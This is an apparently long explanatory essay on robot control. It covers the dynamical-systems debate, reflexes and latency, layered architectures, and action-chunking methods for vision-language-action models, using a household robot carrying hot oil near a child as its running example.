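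Van Gelder thought that minds might work more like the governor than like a computer. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he later contrasted this idea with the dominant view that cognitive agents are digital computers. He meant the governor to show that such a mind is possible. It isn't evidence that people have one or that coupling always works well. For example, if the load is constant and the arms have no friction, the two equations predict swings in speed that keep growing.

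### What a fast computer can match

A digital controller can do the governor's job if it checks the speed often enough. To see how often that is, simplify the engine. Suppose that it is running too fast by an amount $x$, and that a continuous governor reduces the excess at a rate $kx$. With $k = 1$ per second, 36.8% of the excess remains after one second. A digital controller that reads the speed every $h$ seconds, and leaves the valve alone in between, produces

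$$x_{n+1} = (1 - kh)\,x_n$$

At 100 readings a second, 36.6% of the speed error remains after one second, which is so close to the result of continuous control that nobody in the factory would notice the difference. With one reading every two seconds, each correction is twice as big as it should be, so the engine alternates forever between too fast and equally too slow. Longer gaps between readings make the swings grow.

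The digital controller also has to finish its calculation quickly, for the same reasons that delay is dangerous for a balancing robot. If it does, working in separate steps barely worsens its control. The governor's advantage therefore comes from timing, according to the earlier test of the coupling claim.

Van Gelder could fairly reply that he was asking what sort of thing a mind is, and that two machines can do the same job in different ways. But either machine would work for someone who only needs an engine to run at a steady speed.

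### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

Other critics deny that the governor works without representation. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel argues that a representation must stand for something, and something must use it. In the governor, the arm angle carries information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve uses that angle to set the flow of steam. Bechtel thinks the arm angle therefore fits the definition that van Gelder accepted, in which a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately.

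Van Gelder argued that engineers explain the governor perfectly well without mentioning representations. Bechtel answers that their explanation still relies on the angle standing in for the speed, whether or not they use the word. Van Gelder also objected that the angle matches the speed only when the engine has settled down, because the arms need a moment to catch up after a sudden change in load. Bechtel replies that a representation can be wrong, and borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan of a radiation detector that has only ever given false alarms. Its alarms still represent radiation leaks because that is how people use them.

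In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blogger who had always liked van Gelder's governor argument admitted that Bechtel might have changed their mind about some of it. Tonneau, a psychologist, suggests that Bechtel and van Gelder probably disagree because they mean different things by "representation".

Bechtel does think van Gelder's side offers something new about the form a representation can take. Shakey's statements sat in memory until a program used them, while the governor's arm angle changes continuously as part of the process it controls. This difference is more useful to a designer than the argument over the word "representation". A fast layer can hold an estimate of the pan's tilt and update it with every sensor reading, whatever the estimate is called.

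### Walking without a computer

In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described legged machines that walked without computing anything. When he set one going on a gentle downhill slope, it settled into a steady walk with no controller and no motors driving its legs. One leg carries the body forward like an upside-down pendulum while the other swings through like an ordinary one. Each footfall loses some energy, which the machine regains by moving downhill.

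The walk can also correct itself. The simplest model is a wheel with spokes but no rim, rolling down the slope from one spoke to the next. Suppose that its mass is all at the hub and that neighbouring spokes are an angle $\theta$ apart. If $E_n$ is the energy of its motion just before the $n$th landing, and it gains $w$ from the slope with each step, then

$$E_{n+1} = E_n\cos^2\theta + w$$

With spokes 30 degrees apart, $\cos^2\theta$ is 0.75. If someone pushes the wheel, three quarters of the extra energy remains after the next landing and about a quarter after five. Harder landings lose more energy, so the wheel returns to its normal speed without any sensor.

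Engineers later built a three-dimensional version with knees and arms. It was 85 centimetres tall, weighed 4.8 kilograms and walked at about half a metre per second down a slope of 3.1 degrees. Gravity supplied all of the 1.3 watts it used.

Researchers often call this morphological computation, because the shape of the body does work that a computer would otherwise do. The word "computation" is a little generous, since the spoked wheel can't be programmed to do anything else. These machines recover only from small disturbances, and they can't stop if a child steps in front of them. But a mechanical correction starts at once and needs no processor, which makes it attractive when software would respond too slowly.

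### Things the robot cannot sense

In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio pointed out that the governor's task is easy because the speed it regulates is always present and always pushing on its arms. They argued that two kinds of problem are "representation-hungry": those involving things that are absent, imaginary or only possible, and those involving things that belong together for abstract reasons but share no physical feature.

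The household robot faces both problems. It shouldn't leave the pan near the edge of the counter, because a child asleep upstairs may come down later, but it can't sense that from anything in the kitchen. It may also need to keep dangerous objects away from the child, and a knife, a grape and a cup of tea look nothing alike. Faster sensing wouldn't help with either problem, because the robot needs some internal state that stands in for what it can't detect directly.

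Brooks could answer that people often arrange the world so that they don't have to remember things, as when a parent puts a gate across the kitchen door. Such arrangements reduce how much a robot must store, but someone must first imagine what could go wrong, as the parent did before buying the gate.

### A test for each variable

The designer doesn't have to choose one arrangement for the whole robot. Each thing that matters to the task can go through the same test. Estimate the fastest it might plausibly change, and how much it can change before the robot's current action becomes wrong. Then

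$$t_{\text{valid}} = \frac{\text{change the robot can tolerate}}{\text{fastest plausible rate of change}}$$

is how long an observation stays usable. If this is longer than the slow layer needs to look, plan and start a new action, the slow layer can handle it. If it is shorter, the variable needs a closed loop in the fast layer. If it is too short even for the fast layer, the mechanics must handle it or the designer must change the task.

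Suppose that the robot's slow layer takes 2.5 seconds and its fast layer 0.05 seconds. The other figures here are rough guesses that a designer would replace with measurements:

| What changes | Fastest change | Tolerable change | Usable for | What should handle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a walking child | 1 m/s | 0.1 m | 0.1 s | Fast layer |
| Tilt of the pan when a wheel hits a door sill | 40° per second | 4° | 0.1 s | Fast layer or mechanics |
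| Force on the pan as it touches the counter | 10 newtons per millisecond | 20 newtons | 0.002 s | Mechanics |
| Temperature of oil on a lit hob | 0.5 °C per second | 60 °C | 2 minutes | Slow layer |
| Position of the table | Someone moves it once a day | 0.1 m | Usually hours | Slow layer, with a fresh look before setting the pan down |

Predictable changes are an exception to the test. If the robot knows that an automatic door closes after ten seconds, it can plan for that, however fast the door moves. The test only identifies what the fast layer has to watch, so the earlier stopping calculation is still needed.

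The force on the pan is the only entry that changes too quickly for the fast layer. Suppose the robot lowers the pan at 0.1 m/s, and the arm and counter are so stiff that each millimetre of travel after contact adds 100 newtons. By the time the fast layer responds, 0.05 seconds after contact, the hand would have moved another 5 millimetres and the force would have reached 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person. With a soft spring in the wrist that adds only 1 newton per millimetre, the force would reach 5 newtons. Without the spring, the robot would have to lower the pan 25 times more slowly to keep the force within 20 newtons.

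A mechanical change could also give the robot more time to respond to the walking child. If the pan hung from a pivot 30 centimetres above it, like the swinging trays that some waiters use for tea, it would swing forward and tilt when the robot braked, and the oil would stay almost level with the rim. The robot could then brake at 3 m/s² instead of 1.2 m/s². The pan would swing about 8 centimetres towards the child, so the robot would need that much more clearance. Even with that allowance, the time available to respond would rise from 0.12 to about 0.27 seconds. The designer would have to decide whether the extra time justifies a swinging pan of hot oil, and would probably want a damper to stop it swinging once the robot is still.

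## Choosing which responses should be reflexes

Even with a swinging pan, the robot has only about a quarter of a second to respond to a child who walks towards it. Its slow layer takes 2.5 seconds, so something simpler than reasoning has to start the braking. People face the same problem when they stumble or when a cup slips, and the human body handles it with several responses that work at different speeds.

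### How quickly people respond

Suppose you are holding a pan in front of you and someone drops a potato into it. The pan dips, which stretches muscles in your upper arm. Sensors in those muscles send a signal to the spinal cord, where nerve cells send a signal straight back that makes the muscles contract. This response, called the stretch reflex, begins 20 to 25 milliseconds after the stretch, according to *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex*. It is this fast because the signal doesn't have to go through the brain.

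A second burst of muscle activity, the long-latency reflex, follows at 50 to 100 milliseconds. *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways* traces it partly to the spinal cord and partly to the brain, including the motor cortex. The longer route through the brain lets the response take account of the task. *Temporal, but not Directional, Prior Knowledge Shortens Muscle Reflex Latency* reports that when experimenters told people to resist a push, the long-latency reflex grew stronger but the spinal reflex stayed the same.

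People need at least about 100 milliseconds to start a voluntary reaction to a push, and usually around 200 to react to something they see. A person who carried the oil at the robot's speed and braked as gently would therefore also miss the 120-millisecond deadline for the walking child. People avoid accidents in kitchens partly because they hear the child coming, turn the pan away or shout.

The hand works similarly. When the load on a held object suddenly changes, a spinal reflex acts after 25 to 50 milliseconds and a long-latency reflex after 50 to 70, according to *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction*. Part of the long-latency reflex resists voluntary control, and another part changes with the person's intention.

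The instruction to resist comes well before the push, so the person doesn't have to interpret it in the 50 milliseconds afterwards. A robot's designer can borrow this arrangement by having the robot set, before it lifts the pan, how hard its reflex may brake.

### Dewey and the candle

The word "reflex" suggests a one-way sequence from stimulus to response. The philosopher John Dewey objected to this picture in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896). Psychologists of the time liked the example of a child who sees a candle, reaches for it, burns a finger and pulls back. They said the light caused one reflex, the reaching, and the burn caused another, the pulling back.

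Dewey discussed the example of a child who reaches for a candle and gets burned. He pointed out that the child is already looking around before the light reaches their eyes, and that how they move their head and eyes affects what they see. Sight also guides the hand all the way to the flame. After the burn, the candle looks to the child like something that hurts. Dewey concluded that stimulus and response are parts of a continuing circuit, and that psychologists had wrongly treated them as separate events. He added that the same loud noise is a different experience for someone reading, hunting or doing a chemistry experiment.

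The objection matters for a robot because a reflex changes what the sensors detect. When the robot brakes, its body may pitch forward and shift the child's position in the camera image. When the robot draws the pan in, the pan may hide the child, and a badly designed reflex would then let the robot roll on as if the path were clear. Gentle braking from 0.5 m/s takes 0.42 seconds, and the fast layer takes about eight new readings in that time. The designer therefore has to decide what ends a reflex as well as what starts it.

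### Allen's layers

Rodney Brooks's *Elephants Don't Play Chess* describes Allen, a robot his group built in the 1980s. Allen had three layers of behaviour and a ring of sonar sensors, which measure distance from echoes.

The lowest layer avoided collisions. It treated each echo as a force that pushed Allen away from the object and weakened with the square of the distance, and it moved Allen in the direction of the combined force. Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then move away. A halting reflex in this layer also stopped Allen if it was moving forward and something was right in front of it.

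The middle layer made Allen wander by picking a random direction every ten seconds or so. It added this direction to the avoidance forces, and the sum replaced the lowest layer's own steering. The top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them instead of in the random direction. Since avoiding obstacles could push Allen off course, the top layer measured how far the robot had travelled and corrected the heading.

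Brooks called this design a *subsumption architecture* because each new layer includes the behaviour of the layers below. The layers run at the same time, with no central program that must finish before the robot can move. The halting reflex kept working unchanged when Brooks added the upper layers. A robot with hot oil needs this property because its reflex should still slow the wheels if its planner is busy or has crashed.

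In *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (1998), the philosopher Aaron Sloman considered agents that, unlike Allen, have slow reasoning to interrupt. He proposed an *alarm mechanism* that receives signals from every part of the agent and can redirect all those parts at once. It might make an animal freeze, for example, or turn its attention to a noise. The mechanism has to be fast, so it relies on simple pattern matching and will sometimes be wrong. Sloman also suggested a filter with an adjustable threshold, so that minor alarms don't disturb an agent doing something important.

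Allen's halting reflex affects only its wheels. In the kitchen, an alarm would also make the slow layer replace its plan for serving dinner with a plan for where to put the pan.

### When a reflex is the right choice

A reflex is fast because it skips deliberation, so it makes sense only where deliberation would come too late or add little. The robot should need to respond sooner than the slow layer can. A simple detector should be able to recognise the trigger. The same response should be right nearly every time, since a reflex can't weigh up the situation. A false alarm should do little harm, because nothing checks the trigger before the robot acts.

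| Possible reflex | Would reasoning be too late? | Is the trigger easy to recognise? | Is the response nearly always right? | Is a false alarm cheap? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently when something enters the path | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reflex |
| Grip harder when the pan slips | Yes | Yes, by touch | Yes | Yes | Reflex |
| Let go when the handle is too hot | Sometimes | Yes | No, the pan may be full | No | Not a reflex |
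| Pour water on flames | Usually not | Fairly | No, water spreads burning oil | No | Not a reflex |
| Move dangerous objects away from the child | Usually not | No | No | Usually | Slow layer |

The cost of a false alarm also determines how sensitive the trigger can be. Let $p$ be the probability that a child really is in the way when the detector signals one. Let $M$ be the harm if the robot fails to respond to a real child, and $F$ the harm if it responds to nothing. If the response prevents the harm, the robot should respond when

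$$pM > (1-p)F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose a burn is 10,000 times as bad as a needless gentle stop. The robot should then brake even if the chance that a child is present is only 1 in 10,000. If stopping would spill oil on the floor, and the spill is 100 times as bad as a gentle stop, the robot should brake only if the chance is at least about 1 in 100.

Such a sensitive trigger will often be wrong. A fast layer that checks for a child every 0.05 seconds makes 12,000 checks in ten minutes of carrying. If one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, the robot will brake for nothing about 12 times. If it brakes gently while a slower check runs, and drives on after 0.8 seconds when nobody is there, the false alarms will delay dinner by about ten seconds in total. If each one caused a hard stop instead, the robot might spill oil 12 times. Making the response gentler may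 therefore help more than making the detector more accurate.

### A model that writes its own reflexes

Brooks and his colleagues had to build Allen's reflexes by hand. *Acting by Intent, Reacting by Sight* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes ViCoR, a system that lets a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) create its own reflexes while it plays video games.

The model first plays slowly. If a situation keeps coming up and needs a quick response, the model cuts out a picture of the object involved and writes a short program that specifies when to react and what advice to give. A simple detector then compares each new frame with that picture and estimates the time to contact, which is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

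When the conditions are met, the same model processes a small part of the screen with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The image includes a trail showing how the object has moved. The model outputs either an action or a response that none is needed. Later, in its slow mode, it can compare images from before and after the action and revise the reflex, perhaps by making a jump start earlier.

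Across 17 games, ViCoR got 80.4% of the way to the target scores on average. The same model got 66.5% with a visual memory but no reflexes, and 61.8% when it wrote scripts that acted as soon as the detector fired. On the five games that Zhou and Zhang class as real-time, the figures were 43.3%, 25.9% and 32.1%, in the same order. In a timing test on six of the 17 games, a reflex took 1.67 seconds on average and a slow decision took 25.65 seconds.

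A response time of 1.67 seconds is too slow for a reflex in the kitchen, where the robot has to start braking within 1.2 seconds even if the child stands still. One of the largest gains came in Doodle Jump, a platform-jumping game that paused while the model was thinking, so that gain can't show that the model was fast enough for a world that keeps moving. During Pac-Man, the model wrote in its notes that its reflexes were arriving late and that it should keep them for rare emergencies.

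ViCoR is more promising as a slower check after a robot starts to brake gently. Its quick decisions took 0.81 seconds in the shooting game Wolfenstein 3D. The robot's detector could start braking at once, and a model like ViCoR could then decide whether to keep braking.

### Catching a thrown box

Catching needs a faster and more precise response. In *Reflex*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints, to catch cardboard boxes that people threw to it. A box reaches the robot about a second after release. In that time the robot has to move into position, stop the box with its forearms and chest, and stay on its feet.

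The researchers divided the training into three stages. First, the robot learned in simulation to catch by trial and reward, with the simulator supplying the box's position and speed. It then learned to catch with box data that arrived 20 to 60 milliseconds late and sometimes went missing, while a network learned to compress the information the controller needed about the box into eight numbers. Finally, a vision network learned to produce those eight numbers from the robot's camera, while the controller stayed fixed. This saved a lot of computing because the simulator had to draw images only in the last stage.

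The real robot caught 65% of throws from 2.5 metres, 40% from 5 metres and 15% from 7 metres. People caught 85%, 68% and 28% from the same distances. The robot had only 20 throws at each distance, so its true rates could differ from these figures by up to about 20 percentage points. Another project, *Workhorse* (2026), shows a G1 catching a box after about 0.56 seconds in the air but gives success rates only for simulation.

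In simulation, small delays made Jia and colleagues' robot miss many more boxes. It caught 88% with no added delay, 73% with an extra 60 milliseconds and 32% with an extra 120. On the real robot, a similar system typically took 69 milliseconds from camera to command, before the motors began to move.

The experiment also supports Dewey's point. The camera moves with the robot, so a sidestep can shift the box in the image, and the robot's arms hide the box as it gets close. The vision network therefore receives the robot's own movement and the last 25 camera frames, about half a second's worth. Without the earlier frames, the catch rate for throws aimed at the robot fell by 36 percentage points.

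Catching doesn't meet the condition that the same response is nearly always right, since every throw needs a different movement. Training can cover that variation when it comes from quantities such as position and speed. The robot did less well with unfamiliar sizes. In simulation it stopped 86% of large boxes but held on to only 40%. It also never had to judge whether to catch the box at all, though a robot carrying hot oil, for example, should let it fall.

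### The humanoid that kneels

In September 2026, the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid warehouse robot. When its sensors detect people, it moves aside, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a company video in which the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner.

A humanoid robot has a mechanical reason to kneel. A factory robot arm can cut its power in an emergency and stay where it is, but a standing humanoid falls over without power. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to a Chinese trade report, 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), so it could badly injure a person if it fell on them.

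Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier design in which the safety controller sat outside the robot. The controller was meant to protect people, but if communication with it failed, the robot fell, which created a new danger. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot, separate from the main control system, so that it could step in when the main software made an error. The company also added a "category 1 stop", which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled halt.

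Earlier Digit robots had to work behind barriers, but Agility designed Digit 5 to work without them. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) cautions that legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots. Before trusting the kneeling reflex, a buyer would want to know how long kneeling takes and how often the robot does it unnecessarily. Agility expects homes to require far more advanced safety technology than factories do.

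### How reflexes fail

A reflex can respond to the wrong thing. In Wolfenstein 3D, Zhou and Zhang's instant scripts were supposed to shoot guards, but the detector also matched gates, wall textures and dead guards. The scripts acted 98 times, used up the ammunition and killed nobody. When the model checked the image before a script acted, it rejected 16 of 39 triggers. With this check, the system got a third of the way to the target, no further than the slow model did without reflexes.

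A detector can also miss its trigger. In simulation, Jia and colleagues replaced their own vision network with a standard object detector, and the robot caught 66% of red boxes but only 11% of grey ones. Part of this may be because the detector was tuned on real photographs and the images were simulated, but a household robot could fail in the same way if a child's pyjamas matched the floor.

A more sensitive detector misses less but raises more false alarms. Zhou and Zhang tested this tradeoff in four games by varying how closely the screen had to match the stored picture. Loosening the match reduced ViCoR's average progress only from 42.7% to 40.2%, because the model could reject the extra false triggers. Tightening it reduced progress to 35.2%, because the model can't correct a missed trigger when it never receives the scene.

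Adding a different kind of sensor can help. If a camera and a radar each miss one child in 100, and their failures are independent, only one child in 10,000 will be missed by both. The robot will brake whenever either sensor detects something, so it will have about twice as many false alarms, which is tolerable if the braking is gentle. Adding a second camera instead would help less, because both cameras fail in the dark.

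Reflexes can also conflict. Suppose the kitchen robot used Allen's avoidance forces while a child stood one metre ahead of it and a wall was half a metre behind. The force from the child is $1/1^2 = 1$ and the force from the wall is $1/0.5^2 = 4$, so the robot would carry the oil towards the child. Allen's halting reflex would stop it only when the child was right in front. In the hand, a reflex that grips harder when the pan slips could conflict with one that lets go of a hot handle. The designer needs to decide beforehand which reflex takes priority, and that choice depends on what people value.

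Finally, a response that is usually right can be wrong in an unusual context. A hard stop is a sensible reflex for a robot with empty hands, but if the robot is carrying oil, stopping hard would throw the oil towards the child. Kneeling makes sense for a humanoid that might fall, but in the kitchen it could bring the hot pan down to the height of a small child's face.

The robot can handle the contexts its designer foresees by changing its reflexes before it starts a task. When it picks up a full pan, it could switch off kneeling and hard stops and leave only gentle braking. This works only if it knows what it is carrying. If it mistakes the oil for water, it may leave the wrong reflexes on, and it will have no time to reconsider when the child steps out.

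## Connecting slow reasoning to fast control

When the robot picks up a full pan and switches off its hard stop, its slow layer changes how its fast layer will behave. The designer has to decide what information passes between the two layers and which one takes priority when they conflict.

### Three layers in the 1990s

By the late 1980s, engineers had robots like Shakey, which planned but were slow, and robots like Allen, which reacted quickly but were hard to extend to longer tasks. Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that at least three groups then arrived at nearly the same three-layer compromise. The bottom layer, the *controller*, runs simple feedback loops, such as following a wall. The top layer, the *deliberator*, does the slow planning. The middle layer, the *sequencer*, chooses which loops the controller should run and changes them when something goes wrong.

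Gat argues that three layers are natural because they differ in what they store. The controller stores almost nothing, so little in it can go out of date. The sequencer stores a record of what has happened, and the deliberator stores predictions. In the kitchen, the controller would keep the pan level, the sequencer would record that a child went behind the counter, and the deliberator would predict that the table will be free when the robot gets there.

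*Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) gives the example of a repair robot on a space station. The robot's planner lists its tasks: go to a camera site, attach to the hull, unload a repaired camera and detach. For the attaching step, the sequencer checks what the hull is made of and chooses a magnet if it is iron or a gripper if it isn't. It then switches on the skills for that method, along with monitors that report when the robot has docked. If no report comes in time, the sequencer can try something else.

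As in Allen, all the layers run at the same time. Many jobs didn't need the planner. Chip, a robot that ran only the lower two layers, picked up hundreds of pieces of rubbish over many trials.

### A robot model with three speeds

The American company Figure has built a similar division out of neural networks. Figure's *Helix* describes a two-speed model for a humanoid's upper body. *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) extends the model to the whole body and adds a third, faster network for balance.

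| Part | What it receives | What it outputs | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Camera images, the robot's state and an instruction in words | A list of numbers that encodes the current goal | 7 to 9 times a second in the original Helix |
| System 1 | Head and palm cameras, fingertip touch, joint positions and the newest goal from System 2 | A target for every joint | 200 times a second |
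| System 0 | Joint positions, the body's motion and the targets from System 1 | Commands to the motors | 1,000 times a second |

In the original Helix, System 2 had 7 billion parameters and System 1 had 80 million, and each ran on its own processor. System 2 repeatedly overwrote the goal in shared memory, and System 1 read the latest one without waiting for an update. System 1 issued between 22 and 29 commands for each new goal.

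The goal is therefore always slightly old by the time System 1 uses it. Figure accounted for this in training by giving System 1 newer images than System 2, with a gap that matched the delay on the real robot. Without this gap, System 1 would have learned to rely on fresher goals than it receives on the robot.

If a child steps out, System 1 can detect the child in its own camera images without relying on System 2, which may be too slow. If System 2 takes an eighth of a second per pass and the child appears just after a pass begins, the goal won't reflect the child until the next pass ends, a quarter of a second later, which is past the 0.12-second deadline for the walking child.

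Figure shows the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute run of 61 actions. The company gives no success rate, so the run shows that the arrangement can work but not how often.

Other designs pass words between the layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a reasoning model that takes text, images, video and audio and outputs text. A separate vision-language-action model then controls the robot's body. A person can read the slow layer's instruction in a log, such as "carry the pan to the table", but can't read Figure's list of numbers this way. However, the list can encode details that are hard to put into words, and Figure could train both networks together through it, so that System 2 learned to produce goals that System 1 could use.

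### Why robots move in chunks

Many models used as the fast layer are not very fast. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA takes 166 milliseconds to produce an output and runs at 6 commands a second. The 3.3-billion-parameter π0 takes 73 milliseconds, which would allow about 14 commands a second if it produced them one at a time. It reaches 50 commands a second because each output is a chunk of several actions.

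Chunks also make movement more consistent. A robot that chose a new action at every step might start round the left side of a chair and then switch to the right.

The drawback of chunking is that the robot acts on an old view. Suppose that a chunk has 50 actions, the robot executes 50 actions a second, and the policy needs 76 milliseconds to compute a chunk. The child steps out just after the camera takes a picture. The robot finishes computing a chunk based on the picture of the empty doorway, spends a second executing it, then takes another picture and computes again. It first responds to the child after 1.15 seconds, having travelled 58 centimetres. This barely meets the 1.2-second deadline for a child who stands still and is almost ten times too slow for one who walks.

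Many robots execute only the first 25 actions of a chunk before computing a new one, which cuts the worst-case delay to 0.65 seconds. Executing even fewer actions per chunk makes the robot pause more often and gives it more chances to switch between strategies.

### Computing the next chunk during this one

The obvious remedy is to compute the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, work out the gain. If a chunk takes $D$ to execute and $L$ to compute, the longest possible delay between an event and the first movement that takes account of it is

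$$t_{\text{pausing}} = D + 2L, \qquad t_{\text{overlapping}} = 2L$$

The second formula assumes that the computer starts a new chunk as soon as it finishes the last, and that the robot switches to the new chunk immediately. With half-second chunks and a data-centre chip that took 23 milliseconds to compute each one, the worst-case delay fell from 546 milliseconds to 46. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives the limit as the time needed to compute one chunk, but that is right only if the event happens just before the camera takes a picture.

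Switching immediately to the new chunk can make the robot jerk, because the robot has moved since the picture was taken and the new chunk may follow a different strategy. If the old chunk was taking the pan to the left of a chair and the new one goes to the right, the robot will jerk sideways. Averaging the two chunks would send the pan straight into the chair.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, deal with this through *real-time chunking*, which makes each new chunk continue the old one. If the new chunk will be ready in six steps, the robot will execute six more actions of the old chunk in the meantime, so the method fixes the first six actions of the new chunk to match them. The policy then fills in the rest, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph.

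Fixing only those six actions often wasn't enough, because the new chunk could still change strategy straight afterwards. The method therefore also pulls later actions towards the old plan, with a strength that fades. Let $H$ be the length of the chunk, $d$ the number of fixed actions and $s$ the number at the end that the old chunk doesn't cover. The pull on action $i$ in between is

$$W_i = c_i\,\frac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1}, \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}$$

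where $i$ counts from zero. With $H = 50$, $s = 25$ and $d = 6$, the pull is 1 on the six fixed actions, 0.88 on the next one, 0.19 on the sixteenth and zero on the last 25. The policy builds a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them in several passes, and the method applies the pull at every pass. It works with existing policies of this type and needs no retraining.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot, with tasks such as folding laundry, plugging in network cables and lighting a candle with a match. The robot made the same movements 20% faster than when it paused between chunks. With an added delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds, it kept its speed under real-time chunking but slowed down when it paused between chunks. Averaging chunks made the arms shake so badly that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

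These results show that the method tolerates delay when the scene mostly stays still while the robot computes, as it does when the object is a match. If a child is in the way, the pull towards the old plan could even be a drawback, because it makes the robot more likely to continue just when it should change course. A braking reflex should therefore bypass the chunk.

### Planning from where the robot will be

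Real-time chunking also takes extra computation, which raised the time per chunk from 23 to 48 milliseconds on the chip that Tang and colleagues used. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also identifies this extra computation as a drawback, and proposes making the correction during training instead.

VLASH avoids the extra work by giving the policy the robot's predicted position instead of its current one. While the policy computes, the robot will execute actions already chosen, so the software can add those actions to the current position to predict where the robot will be when the new chunk starts. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s with a delay of 0.1 seconds would plan from a point 5 centimetres ahead.

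At first this didn't work well, because existing policies relied on the camera image and largely ignored the robot's position. Tang and colleagues retrained them by pairing each image with the robot's positions and actions at several moments shortly after it was taken. The image alone no longer determined the right action, so the policy had to use the position.

They then compared four methods on two games. In one, a person served a ping-pong ball and the robot had to return it. In the other, the robot hit targets that lit up at random.

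| What the robot does between chunks | Worst-case response | Serves returned | Average targets hit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses to compute | 546 ms | 0 of 20 | 3.2 |
| Switches as soon as the new chunk is ready | 46 ms | 0 of 20 | 8.6 |
| Uses real-time chunking | 97 ms | 0 of 20 | 11.0 |
| Uses VLASH | 46 ms | 11 of 20 | 28.8 |

The response times are for the data-centre chip, but the games ran on a laptop. The 46 milliseconds for immediate switching comes from the formula. With only 20 serves, VLASH's true return rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. It still did far better than immediate switching, which should respond just as quickly, so a short latency isn't enough if the robot plans from a position it has already left.

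VLASH has the robot's future actions but not the child's, so its picture of the child is still out of date by however long the computation takes. This hardly matters when the computation takes 46 milliseconds, because a walking child covers less than 5 centimetres in that time. With a model that takes 2.5 seconds, the child could be 2.5 metres from where the picture shows them. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), whose paper has the same title as the box-catching study, *Reflex*, train a policy to predict what the robot's cameras will see next. This works better for their test tasks, such as catching a ball as it rolls off a slope, than for a child, who may turn round.

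VLASH could respond fast enough to meet the deadline set by the walking child, leaving 74 milliseconds for the camera and the brakes. But the policy would also need to have learned when to brake, and it learns from recordings of people operating robots, which are unlikely to contain many near-collisions with children. A separate braking reflex is easier to test than braking learned by the policy.

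### Reporting back to the slow layer

The fast layer also has to send information up to the slow layer. If a child runs past the doorway in 0.3 seconds and the slow layer samples the scene once a second, it will usually miss the child.

In *ReflexMem*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied this with a robot that had to scoop beans as many times as a lamp had blinked. Each blink lasted about 0.3 seconds. They calculated that if the robot updated its memory once per action chunk, even a perfect detector would get the count right only 8.6% of the time. Their system instead checks every camera frame with small programs that need little compute, and keeps a short record of events, such as "2 of 3 pours completed". It reasons about what to do next only when the record changes.

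The system also checks that an action worked before recording it. On a set of simulated tasks, it succeeded 80.9% of the time with this check and 47.0% when it assumed that each step was done after a fixed time. Gat had similarly argued that controllers should "fail cognizantly", meaning they should detect their own failures because they can't avoid all of them. If the household robot tries to put the pan on the table and the handle catches on its gripper, the slow layer must not plan the next task as if the gripper were empty.

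With the record, the real robot completed all 60 trials across two tasks, while the best alternative completed half of the bean-scooping trials. But Zhong and colleagues knew which events mattered for each task and used a coding model to set up detectors for them. A household robot using this method would need someone to decide beforehand which events to record, such as a child passing a doorway.

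### What language models could control

The slow layer can also be a general-purpose language model with no training in robotics. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models from several companies a range of bodies in *Claude plays robotics*, a study for Anthropic. The simulated bodies included simple machines such as a balancing pendulum, as well as an arm, a four-legged robot with 12 joints and a humanoid with 29. There was also a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2.

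The models controlled these bodies in four ways. With direct control, the model chose each movement or motor force. With code control, it wrote a program that ran the robot. It could also train a new policy with reinforcement learning, or give high-level commands to an existing policy.

For direct control of the legged robots and simple machines, the researchers paused the simulator while the model computed. Controlling the legged robots in real time would take about 83 commands a second. Models that didn't reason step by step managed 0.2 to 0.4, which was roughly 200 to 400 times too slow. With a high reasoning setting, a typical turn took 15 to 60 seconds. The results show what the models might do if they were much faster, but in July 2026 they could not have directly controlled any robot in real time.

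Even with the pauses, direct control mostly failed. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up, and no model ever got the humanoid to stand. The arm was anchored and couldn't fall over, so the researchers didn't pause the simulator while the models reasoned. The models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the arm's kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Claude Mythos Preview did best, with about 11 successes in 200 attempts.

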